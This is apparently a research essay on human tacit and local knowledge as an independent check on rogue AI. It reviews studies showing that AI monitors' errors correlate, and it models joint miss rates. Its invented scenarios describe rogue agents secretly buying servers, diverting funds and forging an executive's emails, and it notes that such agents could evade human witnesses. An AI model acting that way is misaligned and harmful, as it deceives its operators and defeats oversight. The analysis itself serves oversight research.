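# Human tacit, local and physical-world knowledge as an independent way to detect rogue AI

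## Kinds of human knowledge and what makes a detector independent

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful or forbidden actions its operators did not intend, whether or not it hides them. Organisations that run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, largely use other AI systems to look for such actions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as "a default instrument of AI oversight". An AI system used to watch for such actions is an AI defender. People also watch, and few of them work in AI safety. A human overseer is anyone in a position to notice and report AI misbehaviour, including office staff, the owner of a website that an agent visits, and members of the public. Each of them may be a detection channel, which is a route by which evidence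 of a threat reaches someone who can act on it.

Suppose a wholesaler lets an AI agent handle its purchasing, and three AI defenders from three different companies read every message the agent writes and every order it places. The agent starts buying computer hardware for a purpose nobody gave it. Each order has a plausible reason, stays under the spending limit and carries the right cost code, so all three defenders approve it. Then a warehouse worker sees six pallets of servers by the loading door and remembers the site manager saying over lunch that the firm would move out of the building in spring. The worker would have been worse than the defenders at reading the order log, but knows two facts that were never in it, and together they make the delivery look very odd.

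The example is invented, but its elements are not far-fetched. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists seven warning signs that people may be losing control of an AI system. One is acquiring resources without permission, which can include recruiting human helpers, any of whom could become a witness. The value of these witnesses depends on how often AI defenders fail together and on whether people notice what the defenders miss.

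### Why AI defenders miss the same threat

Language models do not fail independently. If they did, a handful of them would be enough as detectors, because three that each miss 5% of attempts would all miss the same attempt about once in 8,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them with different designs.

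That 60% is how often the models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes how often both models fail when at least one does from how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. The rate of joint failure matters more for oversight, because a defender that only has to say "harmful" or "harmless" can miss a threat only by saying "harmless", so two defenders that miss the same threat always give the same wrong answer.

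Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and each was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 deliberately varied items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators on the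 same kinds of item were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

Language models also make the same errors in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models which erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to nearly every question. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a common basic architecture as possible explanations, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

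Using defender models from different vendors helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models the same true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. Tieman and Markou gained more from diversity by selecting models according to how differently they compose text. Their selected groups of five gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote.

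Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have since replaced, and from exam-style questions, in which no one is trying to fool the model. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) is closer to a defender's real work. It had five models search computer logs for traces of an intruder, and their results differed a good deal. In one set of raw logs, only Gemini 2.5 Pro found an attacker's move from one machine to another. A larger set held 19 such moves, of which the five models found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6. Even if none of these finds overlapped, they would total 18, so all five models missed at least one move. A mixed set of AI defenders is therefore worth having, but it still leaves correlated misses, which are threats that several detectors fail to notice for the same reason.

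### Five things a person may have to go on

What a person on the spot knows comes in several forms, and they give way to AI at different speeds.

- Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. A payroll clerk of twenty years looks at a timesheet and feels that someone has made it up, and only later, if at all, works out why.
- Organisational context is knowledge of how a workplace really runs, as opposed to how its documents describe it. The handbook says the head of purchasing signs large orders; everyone in the building knows that the deputy does.
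- Physical observation is what someone sees, hears, smells or touches. A cleaner finds the server room hot and noisy on a Sunday, when nobody should be using it.
- Personal relationships tell people whom to trust and how a particular person behaves. A woman gets a text message from her brother asking for a loan, and knows that he would have rung.
- Off-network signals are information that exists only in places no connected device records. Two managers go for a walk, leave their phones on their desks, and agree to drop a supplier.

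Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about particular people, places and current circumstances. It includes organisational context, physical observation and much of what people know about each other. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the idea of local knowledge famous, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins did the same for tacit knowledge. The categories overlap. For example, the site manager's remark over lunch is organisational context, and also an off-network signal if no phone on the table was recording.

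### Different information and different judgement

A person may disagree with an AI defender because they have seen something it has not, or because they have looked at the same thing and reached a different conclusion. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses an earlier model of human–AI teamwork built on these two differences, called information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. Most experiments measure capability asymmetry, because showing people and models the same items is easier than recreating a workplace in a laboratory.

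*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment on safety tasks. In it, 416 paid online raters judged 3,957 items, including transcripts of AI agents that might be deceiving their users or planning something unsafe. Groups of three raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. Their errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini did with each other (0.60). So people's judgements are partly independent of models' judgements even when both see the same material. This advantage was smaller among raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions, where the 36.7% fell to 20.6%, though the comparison was observational and cannot prove that the suggestions caused the drop. The raters also had no first-hand knowledge of the cases, such as someone working in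 the office where the agent was running might have.

People's errors can be less varied than those of AI systems. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared programs written by people with programs written by AI. The two groups tended to fail on different test cases, but failures overlapped more among the human programs than among the AI programs.

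Private information consists of facts a person has that a given AI system does not have as input and cannot derive from its input. Even if a more capable defender comes to judge transcripts as well as the best rater does, it cannot learn of a lunchtime remark from an order log that holds no trace of it. If the landlord has advertised the building, though, or the manager's calendar is full of meetings with removal firms, a good enough model may work out that the firm is leaving, and the worker's knowledge is then no longer private with respect to that model. An AI defender may also lack a fact that the rogue AI has. The person who knows it still helps the defenders, but the rogue AI can plan for that person.

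Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the idea into mathematics. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of sources, and a signal's value is how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally. The measure that matters for a team is a signal's marginal value, which is the value of both signals together minus the value of the one the team already has. This can far exceed what the signal is worth alone. In their example of a very rare disease, the AI has historical records and laboratory patterns, and the doctor has bedside observations that are not in the data. Neither has enough evidence to start treatment alone, but together they may. Rogue behaviour that is rare and costly to act on has the same structure. Neither six pallets by a door nor a faintly unusual order log would justify shutting down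 a purchasing system, but an investigator who has both has a reason to look.

In their model, the overlap between the AI's information and the person's also depends on whether the AI draws on a fixed pool of accessible sources. If the pool is fixed, the overlap stays about the same as the AI grows more capable, because better reasoning extracts more from the pool but doesn't reach facts outside it. If the pool grows, because of new sensors or because people write more down, the overlap can grow too.

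In a simulation in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), the fewer inputs a person and a machine shared, the more they gained from combining their views on each case instead of dividing the cases between them. So when people have private information, it would be a mistake to send them only the cases that the AI finds hard, because it may find the purchasing orders very easy.

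Tacit knowledge can fall on either side of this division. If the payroll clerk and an AI defender are looking at the same timesheet, the clerk's feeling is a different judgement of shared information, which a model might learn from enough examples. If the feeling comes from having watched the employee arrive late all month, it rests on private information. The two look alike from the outside, and telling them apart takes a formal test of whether the expert's view still predicts the outcome among cases the model cannot distinguish.

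### How much a second detector adds

The quantity to reduce is the joint miss rate, the share of attempts that neither the AI defenders nor any person notices:

joint miss rate = AI miss rate × chance that the person also misses, given that the AI missed

If the AI defenders miss 5% of 1,000 attempts, they miss 50. If people catch 10 of those 50 (20%), 40 attempts go undetected, or 4% of the total. If people catch 20 of them (40%), the rate falls to 3%. But if people notice only what the AI notices, they catch none of the 50 and the rate stays at 5%, no matter how many of the other 950 they would have spotted.

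Everything hangs on the words "given that the AI missed". A person's overall success rate says almost nothing about it. Someone who notices 200 of the 1,000 attempts might notice all of the 50 that matter or none of them, so the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 5%. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If two detectors have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

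joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In their illustration, error rates of 10% and 5% give a joint rate of 0.5% if the errors are independent and as much as 5% if they overlap completely. For defenders that miss 5% and a person who misses 80%, the formula gives a joint rate of 4% plus 8.7% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.11 would therefore cancel the whole benefit of adding the person, while a correlation of −0.11 would lower the joint rate to 3%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that negative correlation of this sort also lets a decision-maker build strategies guaranteed to improve on acting without the AI's predictions.

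There is reason to expect some positive correlation, because models learn from what people have written and may pick up human blind spots. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters were already biased on much the same topics, and in the same direction, as the models later were, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure is based on only five topic categories and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also measures bias in judgement, which is a poor guide to whether someone was present to see a particular event.

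A detector's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 laypeople and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-made ones. People flagged 48.5% of the most convincing fakes, and the models flagged 5.9% on average. But people also called 36% of the genuine photographs fake, while the models called none of them fake. The errors of people and models were largely uncorrelated, but that alone doesn't make people a good second detector. A coin toss would also have flagged about half of the fakes, and its errors are independent of everyone's. Independence helps only when the detector also has some evidence to go on. Private information is attractive because it gives a reason to expect a detector to be both independent and right.

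One reason for the extra detector to be a person is that the benefit of adding AI models shrinks quickly. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, a second AI model exposed about two-fifths of the better model's errors, twice the 20% in the example above. But in Kohli's panel, the first five judges supplied 90% of the independence that all nine had. The 5% in the example is what all the defenders missed, and a tenth AI defender will mostly miss it too.

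### Small chances, many times over

A detector too weak to rely on for any single act can still make a long campaign risky for a rogue AI, because each act is another chance for somebody to notice. If that chance is 2% per act, the chance that somebody notices at least one of 100 acts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For ten acts it is about 18%, and it passes 50% at 35 acts.

The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but the same assumption would make the human unnecessary. An AI defender that misses 5% of acts independently would miss two in a row only once in 400 times. The case for weak human detectors depends on the AI's misses repeating, which they tend to do because a disguise that passes once will tend to pass again when the same software reads a similar order. People's misses can repeat too. A worker who has accepted one strange delivery as normal will probably accept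 the next, and one false explanation from a supervisor can settle many questions at once. The chances also aren't independent if all the acts take place where nobody is looking, or if the rogue AI changes its methods after a near miss.

The effect can be large. Suppose the average chance that someone notices an act is still 2%, but half of all schemes run at sites where the chance is 4% and half at sites where it is zero. After 100 acts, the chance that someone has noticed a scheme is about 49%. In the extreme case, 2% of schemes are obvious from the first act and the rest stay invisible, so the chance is 2% after one act and still 2% after 100. Dependence can also help the observers, since a person who has noticed one odd thing starts looking for others. There may also be no long campaign to notice, if a single act does the harm.

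### Three positions

Humans may keep their advantage because some of what they know never takes a form that an AI system can receive. AI may instead acquire most of this knowledge through sensors, inference from the traces people leave, and codification, which turns what a person knows into data or text that others can use. Whether or not AI acquires the knowledge, a capable adversary may get around it by acting where no one is looking, behaving as witnesses expect, or misleading the people who would otherwise raise the alarm.

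## The case that people know things AI systems cannot obtain

The belief that some human knowledge will remain unavailable to AI is older than language models, and its defenders usually start from Friedrich Hayek, Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins. None of them was writing about detecting misbehaving AI, and their arguments differ more than they seem to. Hayek wrote about facts that never reach a central office, Polanyi about skills that nobody can put into words, and Collins about which kinds of unspoken knowledge machines might still acquire.

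### Facts of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He objected that no planner could ever have all the facts needed to work out the best use of a country's resources by logic alone, because those facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of separate people. A panel of well-chosen experts might have the scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". This includes knowing that a machine is standing idle. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities.

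Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that even a large mechanised plant relies on small daily adjustments to circumstances that were unknown the day before. The knowledge is also lost in the statistics that a central authority works from, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

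The point about summaries has weakened since 1945, because an AI system can read every invoice separately instead of relying on averages. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI undercuts Hayek's case for decentralisation. The point about change holds up better. If a firm wrote down everything its staff knew on Monday, some of it would be wrong by Wednesday, and whatever they had learned since would be missing. So someone who thinks people will keep their advantage can accept that AI will absorb all existing workplace knowledge, and base the case on the new facts that turn up each day.

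Deploying AI could also create private information as well as use it up, though this is speculative. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, draws on the anthropologist James Scott's idea that the more rigid an official scheme is, the more unofficial practice people need to keep it going. Horning expects new local know-how to grow up around AI systems too. Staff who work with an AI purchasing agent, for example, might learn which of its orders always need correcting, which would help them notice when it began to behave differently.

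### Knowing without being able to say

Polanyi, who wrote about skill, began *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with things that people know but cannot put into words, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle. The often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" comes from another of his works, *The Tacit Dimension*.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face as a whole and relies on its details without attending to them. Polanyi calls awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the details subsidiary, and argues that nobody can be aware of the same detail in both ways at once. A cyclist who concentrated entirely on separate muscle movements could not ride. A person can therefore be sure of a judgement and have little idea what it is based on.

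Two of Polanyi's examples come close to detection. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking. In an experiment, the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. People soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. A clerk who feels that a message is wrong may likewise be reacting correctly to a sign they cannot identify, and a firm that acts only on stated reasons would miss the warning.

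All this concerns how much people can explain of what they know, and leaves open what a second observer could learn from the same clues. Polanyi describes medical students and insect taxonomists learning to recognise specimens through practice under a teacher, because books cannot convey the skill. Machine-learning systems also learn from examples, and they now recognise faces without anyone telling them which features to use.

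### Collins's three kinds

Collins thought that Polanyi's term covered too much. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could explain but hasn't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins gives secrets as one cause. Another is "mismatched saliences", where it does not occur to one person that another needs to be told.
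- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. The rules of a language are an example.

Collins thinks only collective knowledge is out of machines' reach. People can make relational knowledge explicit a piece at a time, and science can in principle explain what bodies do. But nobody can explain social life scientifically, and Collins sees no way to get there in small steps from current knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but how imperfect a loaf can be and still pass depends on what people accept. Likewise, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent's head with a baseball bat, and only the group's standards make that the wrong move.

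Predictions about what computers will never do have a poor record. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both argued that computers would never drive. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Driving involves dealing with other people's habits and conventions, but nobody had to explain "the social" before computers could do it. Collins did hedge his general claim, saying that collective knowledge resists explanation only "as far as we can foresee".

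Collins ranks kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to spell out, and the order is nearly reversed when they are ranked by how useful they are for catching a rogue AI. The site manager's lunchtime remark about leaving the building is relational knowledge, the kind that is easiest to hand over, and anyone at the table could have typed it into a computer in ten seconds. A rogue AI would lack it only because nobody has passed it on. Collective knowledge is harder to spell out, but a whole society shares it and people's writing is full of it, so a rogue AI trained on that writing may know what people generally accept about as well as any witness does. Collins notes that until somebody passes relational knowledge on, another person can get it only by dealing with someone who has it.

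### Present-day defenders

The computer scientist Peter Denning makes the most sweeping version of the claim. In *Turing's Mistake* (2027), he argues that a computer can process only what has a physical encoding, and that tacit knowledge resists encoding. He calls this the representation problem and concludes that "machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas where Denning thinks the problem applies: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His main historical evidence is Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common sense down as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, still too few to turn expert systems into experts.

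Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write their common sense down, but weaker evidence that machines cannot pick it up some other way. Language models now handle many everyday questions without anyone having typed in the answers. Denning replies that they manipulate words without understanding them. Even if that is right, it gives little protection against a rogue AI, which only needs to predict what a finance director's colleagues will find normal and can do that without knowing what it is like to be the director.

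The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to more ordinary obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they observe that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, let alone in a form AI could learn passively. Developers therefore have to improve their products through use, sector by sector and sometimes one organisation at a time, and privacy rules and reluctance to share data slow them down.

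They also describe a model that an attacker asks to write a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because the rest of the scheme exists only in the attacker's code. A developer could give the model far more information about its users, but that would violate the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the access its task requires, and would create new ways to steal personal data. So there is a reason to withhold some information from AI defenders even when the technology to provide it exists. Applying the same principle to working agents would also withhold some information from a rogue one.

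They have held to this view as AI has improved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better capabilities alone will not compress the other two. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, again named human and organisational change as the main limit on how fast AI transforms society.

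This claim is about pace. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Slow change across the economy is also little reassurance to a firm that has already given an agent access to its email, calendar and purchasing. A rogue agent would be working in such a firm, where it would have the most information to learn from.

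### From a private fact to a caught AI

These ideas can be assembled into an argument about detection that goes beyond what any of these writers claimed.

1. **Some facts about a workplace never become data that an AI system can read.** Hayek supports this directly, as do Collins on relational knowledge and *AI as Normal Technology* on organisations. They describe how things are, which is no guarantee that they will stay that way.
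2. **A rogue AI's actions have effects among the people who hold those facts.** Goods arrive, money moves, or somebody receives an instruction. This is an added assumption about what the AI is doing, and it fails if all the harm happens inside computers that nobody on the spot has reason to look at.
3. **Those people compare what they see with what they expected.** Polanyi gives a reason to think that they can do this without being able to say how. Whether they will do it on a busy afternoon is a separate question of fact.
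4. **The AI cannot fit its conduct to expectations it does not know.** This too is an addition, though Hayek comes near it. The rogue AI is in the position of the central planner, making plans for places whose circumstances it cannot see. But a planner's ignorance shows up as waste whether or not anyone is suspicious, while a rogue AI's ignorance matters only if somebody notices the result. The AI may also be lucky, or act where nobody expects anything in particular.
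5. **Whoever notices tells someone who can act.** Hayek did say that local knowledge is of use only if its holder makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. The reporting has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose a building firm's AI agent, which handles email and invoices, has begun diverting money to rent computing power. It sends the accounts assistant a message in the operations director's name, with an invoice from the firm's usual IT supplier and a request to pay it today. The sum is under the limit, the project code is right and the wording matches ten years of the director's emails. The AI defenders find nothing wrong. But that morning, in the car park, the director told the assistant that this supplier had let the firm down too often and would not be paid again until the two companies had met. The request contradicts that conversation, so the assistant goes to ask the director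 in person.

The remark was a few hours old and only two people knew of it, so the agent had no reason to choose a different supplier, and its skill at forging messages didn't help. The assistant may also have felt that the message did not sound like the director, which is the sort of judgement Polanyi had in mind. That feeling is weaker evidence here, because the agent has read every email the director sent and may imitate the style better than the assistant can judge it. If the director had stopped paying the supplier in March, the agent might have inferred the quarrel from the gap in the accounts.

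Some invented numbers show how fragile the chain is. Suppose a forged instruction contains eight details about which colleagues have private expectations, and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, it gets all eight right 43% of the time and makes at least one mistake 57% of the time. If a colleague notices something odd in one out of three faulty messages and asks about it half the time, the firm catches 57% × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 9.5% of the forgeries. If the agent learns enough to get each detail right 98% of the time, the catch rate falls to 2.5%. Getting staff to ask every time would double the catch rate in either case.

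### Hard to say and hidden are different things

The argument is easy to overstate because people use "tacit" both for knowledge that is hard to express and for knowledge that simply hasn't been recorded.

| | Evidence is in data an AI system can read | Evidence is in no record |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to say | The purchasing rules in the staff handbook | The director's remark in the car park |
| Hard to say | A payroll clerk's feel for a made-up timesheet | A sense, from standing in the workshop, that the crew is hiding something |

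Only the right-hand column contains private information. The clerk's feel for timesheets is a judgement about shared data, and researchers have begun to test how much of this kind of skill models can extract. The sense that the crew is hiding something is private but hard to use, because a manager will ask for a reason and the person can't give one. The director's remark is the most useful of the four for catching a rogue AI, because nobody has recorded it and the assistant can repeat it in one sentence to anyone who asks.

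### Holding a fact and seeing that it matters

Somebody does have to ask, though, or the assistant has to realize unprompted that the fact matters. Collins's mismatched saliences are a problem for the human overseer here, because the same mismatch that keeps a fact out of the data will often keep it from an investigator too. The warehouse worker never entered the coming move into the purchasing system because it didn't occur to the worker that the system needed it, and the worker may never mention it to the security team for the same reason.

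Hayek pointed out that people on the spot cannot decide well from their surroundings alone, because they also need to know how their decisions fit into the wider economy. Prices solve this problem while conveying very little information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, most of them without ever learning why it rose. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe a price as a compressed but usable summary of a large amount of detail.

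Market prices combine what many people separately know, but no similar signal combines their suspicions. One employee sees six pallets, another sees a small overspend, and a night guard hears fans running, but none of them learns that the others have noticed something too. A firm would have to create that signal itself, perhaps by sending the people who would see the results a short weekly list of what the agent has bought and arranged.

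A person who senses that something is wrong may still have no time to act on it. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Denning and Arquilla, 2022) discusses a drone strike during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. An algorithm tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber, and a human operator authorised the strike, which killed a family trying to leave. According to the news reports the paper cites, the operator was unsure whether the car was a danger but had too little time to find out. The point about time still holds, although the paper's wider prediction, that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts, has not held up. If an agent can send an invoice and move the money within seconds, the accounts assistant has no chance to walk down the corridor unless the firm builds in a delay.

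## The case that AI will acquire most of this knowledge

The accounts assistant could catch the forged invoice because only two people knew what the director had said in the car park. Several economists expect firms to move much of what their staff know into AI systems because it is profitable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the fullest case in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They suppose that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and ask whether Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot would still hold. They write about economic efficiency, not rogue AI, but they explain precisely what keeps knowledge with people and what would move it into AI systems.

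### A café manager and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a franchise. Each café has an information asset, which is its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The parties first agree who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning which dishes local people like and which suppliers are reliable. Finally they produce and divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends on what it adds to every group it could work in, including how well it could do alone. Ownership affects how well each party could do if they fell out, and therefore how much effort each thinks is worth making beforehand.

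In the model, local knowledge is inalienable if only the local manager can own it. For example, headquarters can buy a café's ovens but not the manager's sense of what will sell on a wet Tuesday. The model also assumes that a café is worth nothing to a group that lacks the local knowledge that goes with it. This is a strong assumption, because a café run without that knowledge can still sell coffee.

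Who should own the cafés depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by its value when headquarters directs only one. Local autonomy, *α*, is the fraction of that one-café value that the manager could get without headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no numerical example, so suppose that an extra day spent learning local tastes is worth £60 to a manager and headquarters working together with one café. Let *λ* be 1.8 and *α* be 0.2. The model's rule for dividing the proceeds gives a weight of 1/6 to what the manager adds in partnership with headquarters and 1/2 to what the manager could do alone. A third part, for all three parties working together, is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest of the manager's reward for that day is:

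| | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is inalienable | 60/6 + (0.2 × 60)/2 = £16 | 60/6 = £10 |
| Knowledge can be transferred | 60/6 + (0.2 × 60)/2 = £16 | (1.8 × 60)/6 = £18 |

In the top row, headquarters gets nothing from owning the second café while that café's manager is absent, because the manager's knowledge is absent too. The first manager loses the fallback of working alone and gains nothing. Headquarters has the same incentives whether or not it owns the cafés, so the algebra leads to Hayek's conclusion that the managers should own them.

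In the bottom row, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the gain from running the cafés together outweighs the lost fallback. Headquarters also has more reason to invest. Central ownership is always better when *λ* exceeds 1 + 3*α*, which is 1.6 here. It can also be better at lower values of *λ* if headquarters' contribution is valuable enough.

Being able to transfer the knowledge is no use to a headquarters that cannot digest it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* similar managers and let headquarters process only *K* of their cafés. The condition becomes

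*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and the same *α*, headquarters would need a multiplier of about 2.5 if it could process five of them, but only 1.78 if it could process seven, so seven is enough at *λ* = 1.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* greatly. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, whereas models in 2025 could already take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

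### How the knowledge gets out

According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI makes local knowledge transferable in three ways. It turns archives and operating records into data that a distant manager can search. It learns skills from records of experts at work, such as transcripts and eye movements. It also finds patterns nobody knew about, for instance in payment fraud. In an example like Hayek's, they say a shopkeeper might once have known more than any executive about half-empty lorries or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things from its till data.

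All three ways, though, start from something a device has already captured, such as ice cream sales recorded by a till. That makes them a stronger answer to Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell than to the problem of secrets that were never recorded, such as a remark in a car park.

Ide and Talamàs (2025) develop the answer to Polanyi in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Older software automated mental work that people could spell out as rules, and robots did the same for manual work. AI learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. It can store a skill in its parameters in a form that Ide and Talamàs call "codifiable to machines but not humans". They leave manual work that people can't spell out as rules, such as caregiving and construction, to a future "physical AI".

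Once an AI system has learned a skill, it can apply it far more widely than the person who first had it. In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers take the problems they cannot solve to an expert, who has limited time to help. If each request takes a tenth of the expert's time and workers solve 80% of problems alone, one expert can support 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. An AI system with the same skill can run on as much computing power as the firm chooses to rent. If it learned a payroll clerk's ability to spot an invented timesheet, it could check every timesheet in every branch. Ide and Talamàs assume, with support from examples in other research, that AI can learn such skills, and they work out what would follow for wages and firms.

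*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) gives the example of NotCo, a company that makes plant-based food. Its AI system, Giuseppe, searched chemical and ingredient data for a milk substitute and proposed a recipe containing dill, which turned the milk green. Everyone in the kitchen knew that milk should not be green, but nobody had thought to tell the system. NotCo's chefs then made, tasted and corrected Giuseppe's proposals, and the company fed their judgements back to it, so the chefs never had to write their taste down as rules. One result, a milk made with pineapple and cabbage, reached American shops in 2020. NotCo now sells other food companies access to Giuseppe, including what it learned from the chefs.

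The green milk example supports both sides. The system missed something obvious to anyone on the spot, but a spoilt batch and some feedback were enough to correct the mistake. The mistake was also easy to see, and a rogue AI hiding what it is doing would try to avoid mistakes like that.

### Bigger firms, or better-equipped managers?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They cite the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, where in the 1980s a computer system at headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers had less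 than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that past trends may not predict what stronger AI will do. Market shares are also weak evidence about knowledge, because firms can grow through mergers and cheap capital too. The Mrs. Fields case is more direct, because it shows who made the decisions. But a 1987 system cannot have absorbed everything the shop managers knew, only enough for the company to stop asking them. A firm can centralise decisions while its local managers keep much knowledge that it doesn't use, and a manager who only carries out the plan may still notice when it becomes strange.

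Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why decisions might stay local. People are better at reading faces and voices, and at handling rare situations for which there is little data. Laws may require a human decision, and customers may want one. They expect the first two advantages to shrink as AI improves, and say that insisting on them contradicts the premise of the volume they were writing for, which was about transformative AI. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI becoming that capable. Rare situations matter more for oversight than for running cafés, because an AI system going rogue is rare and a firm may have no example of it to learn from.

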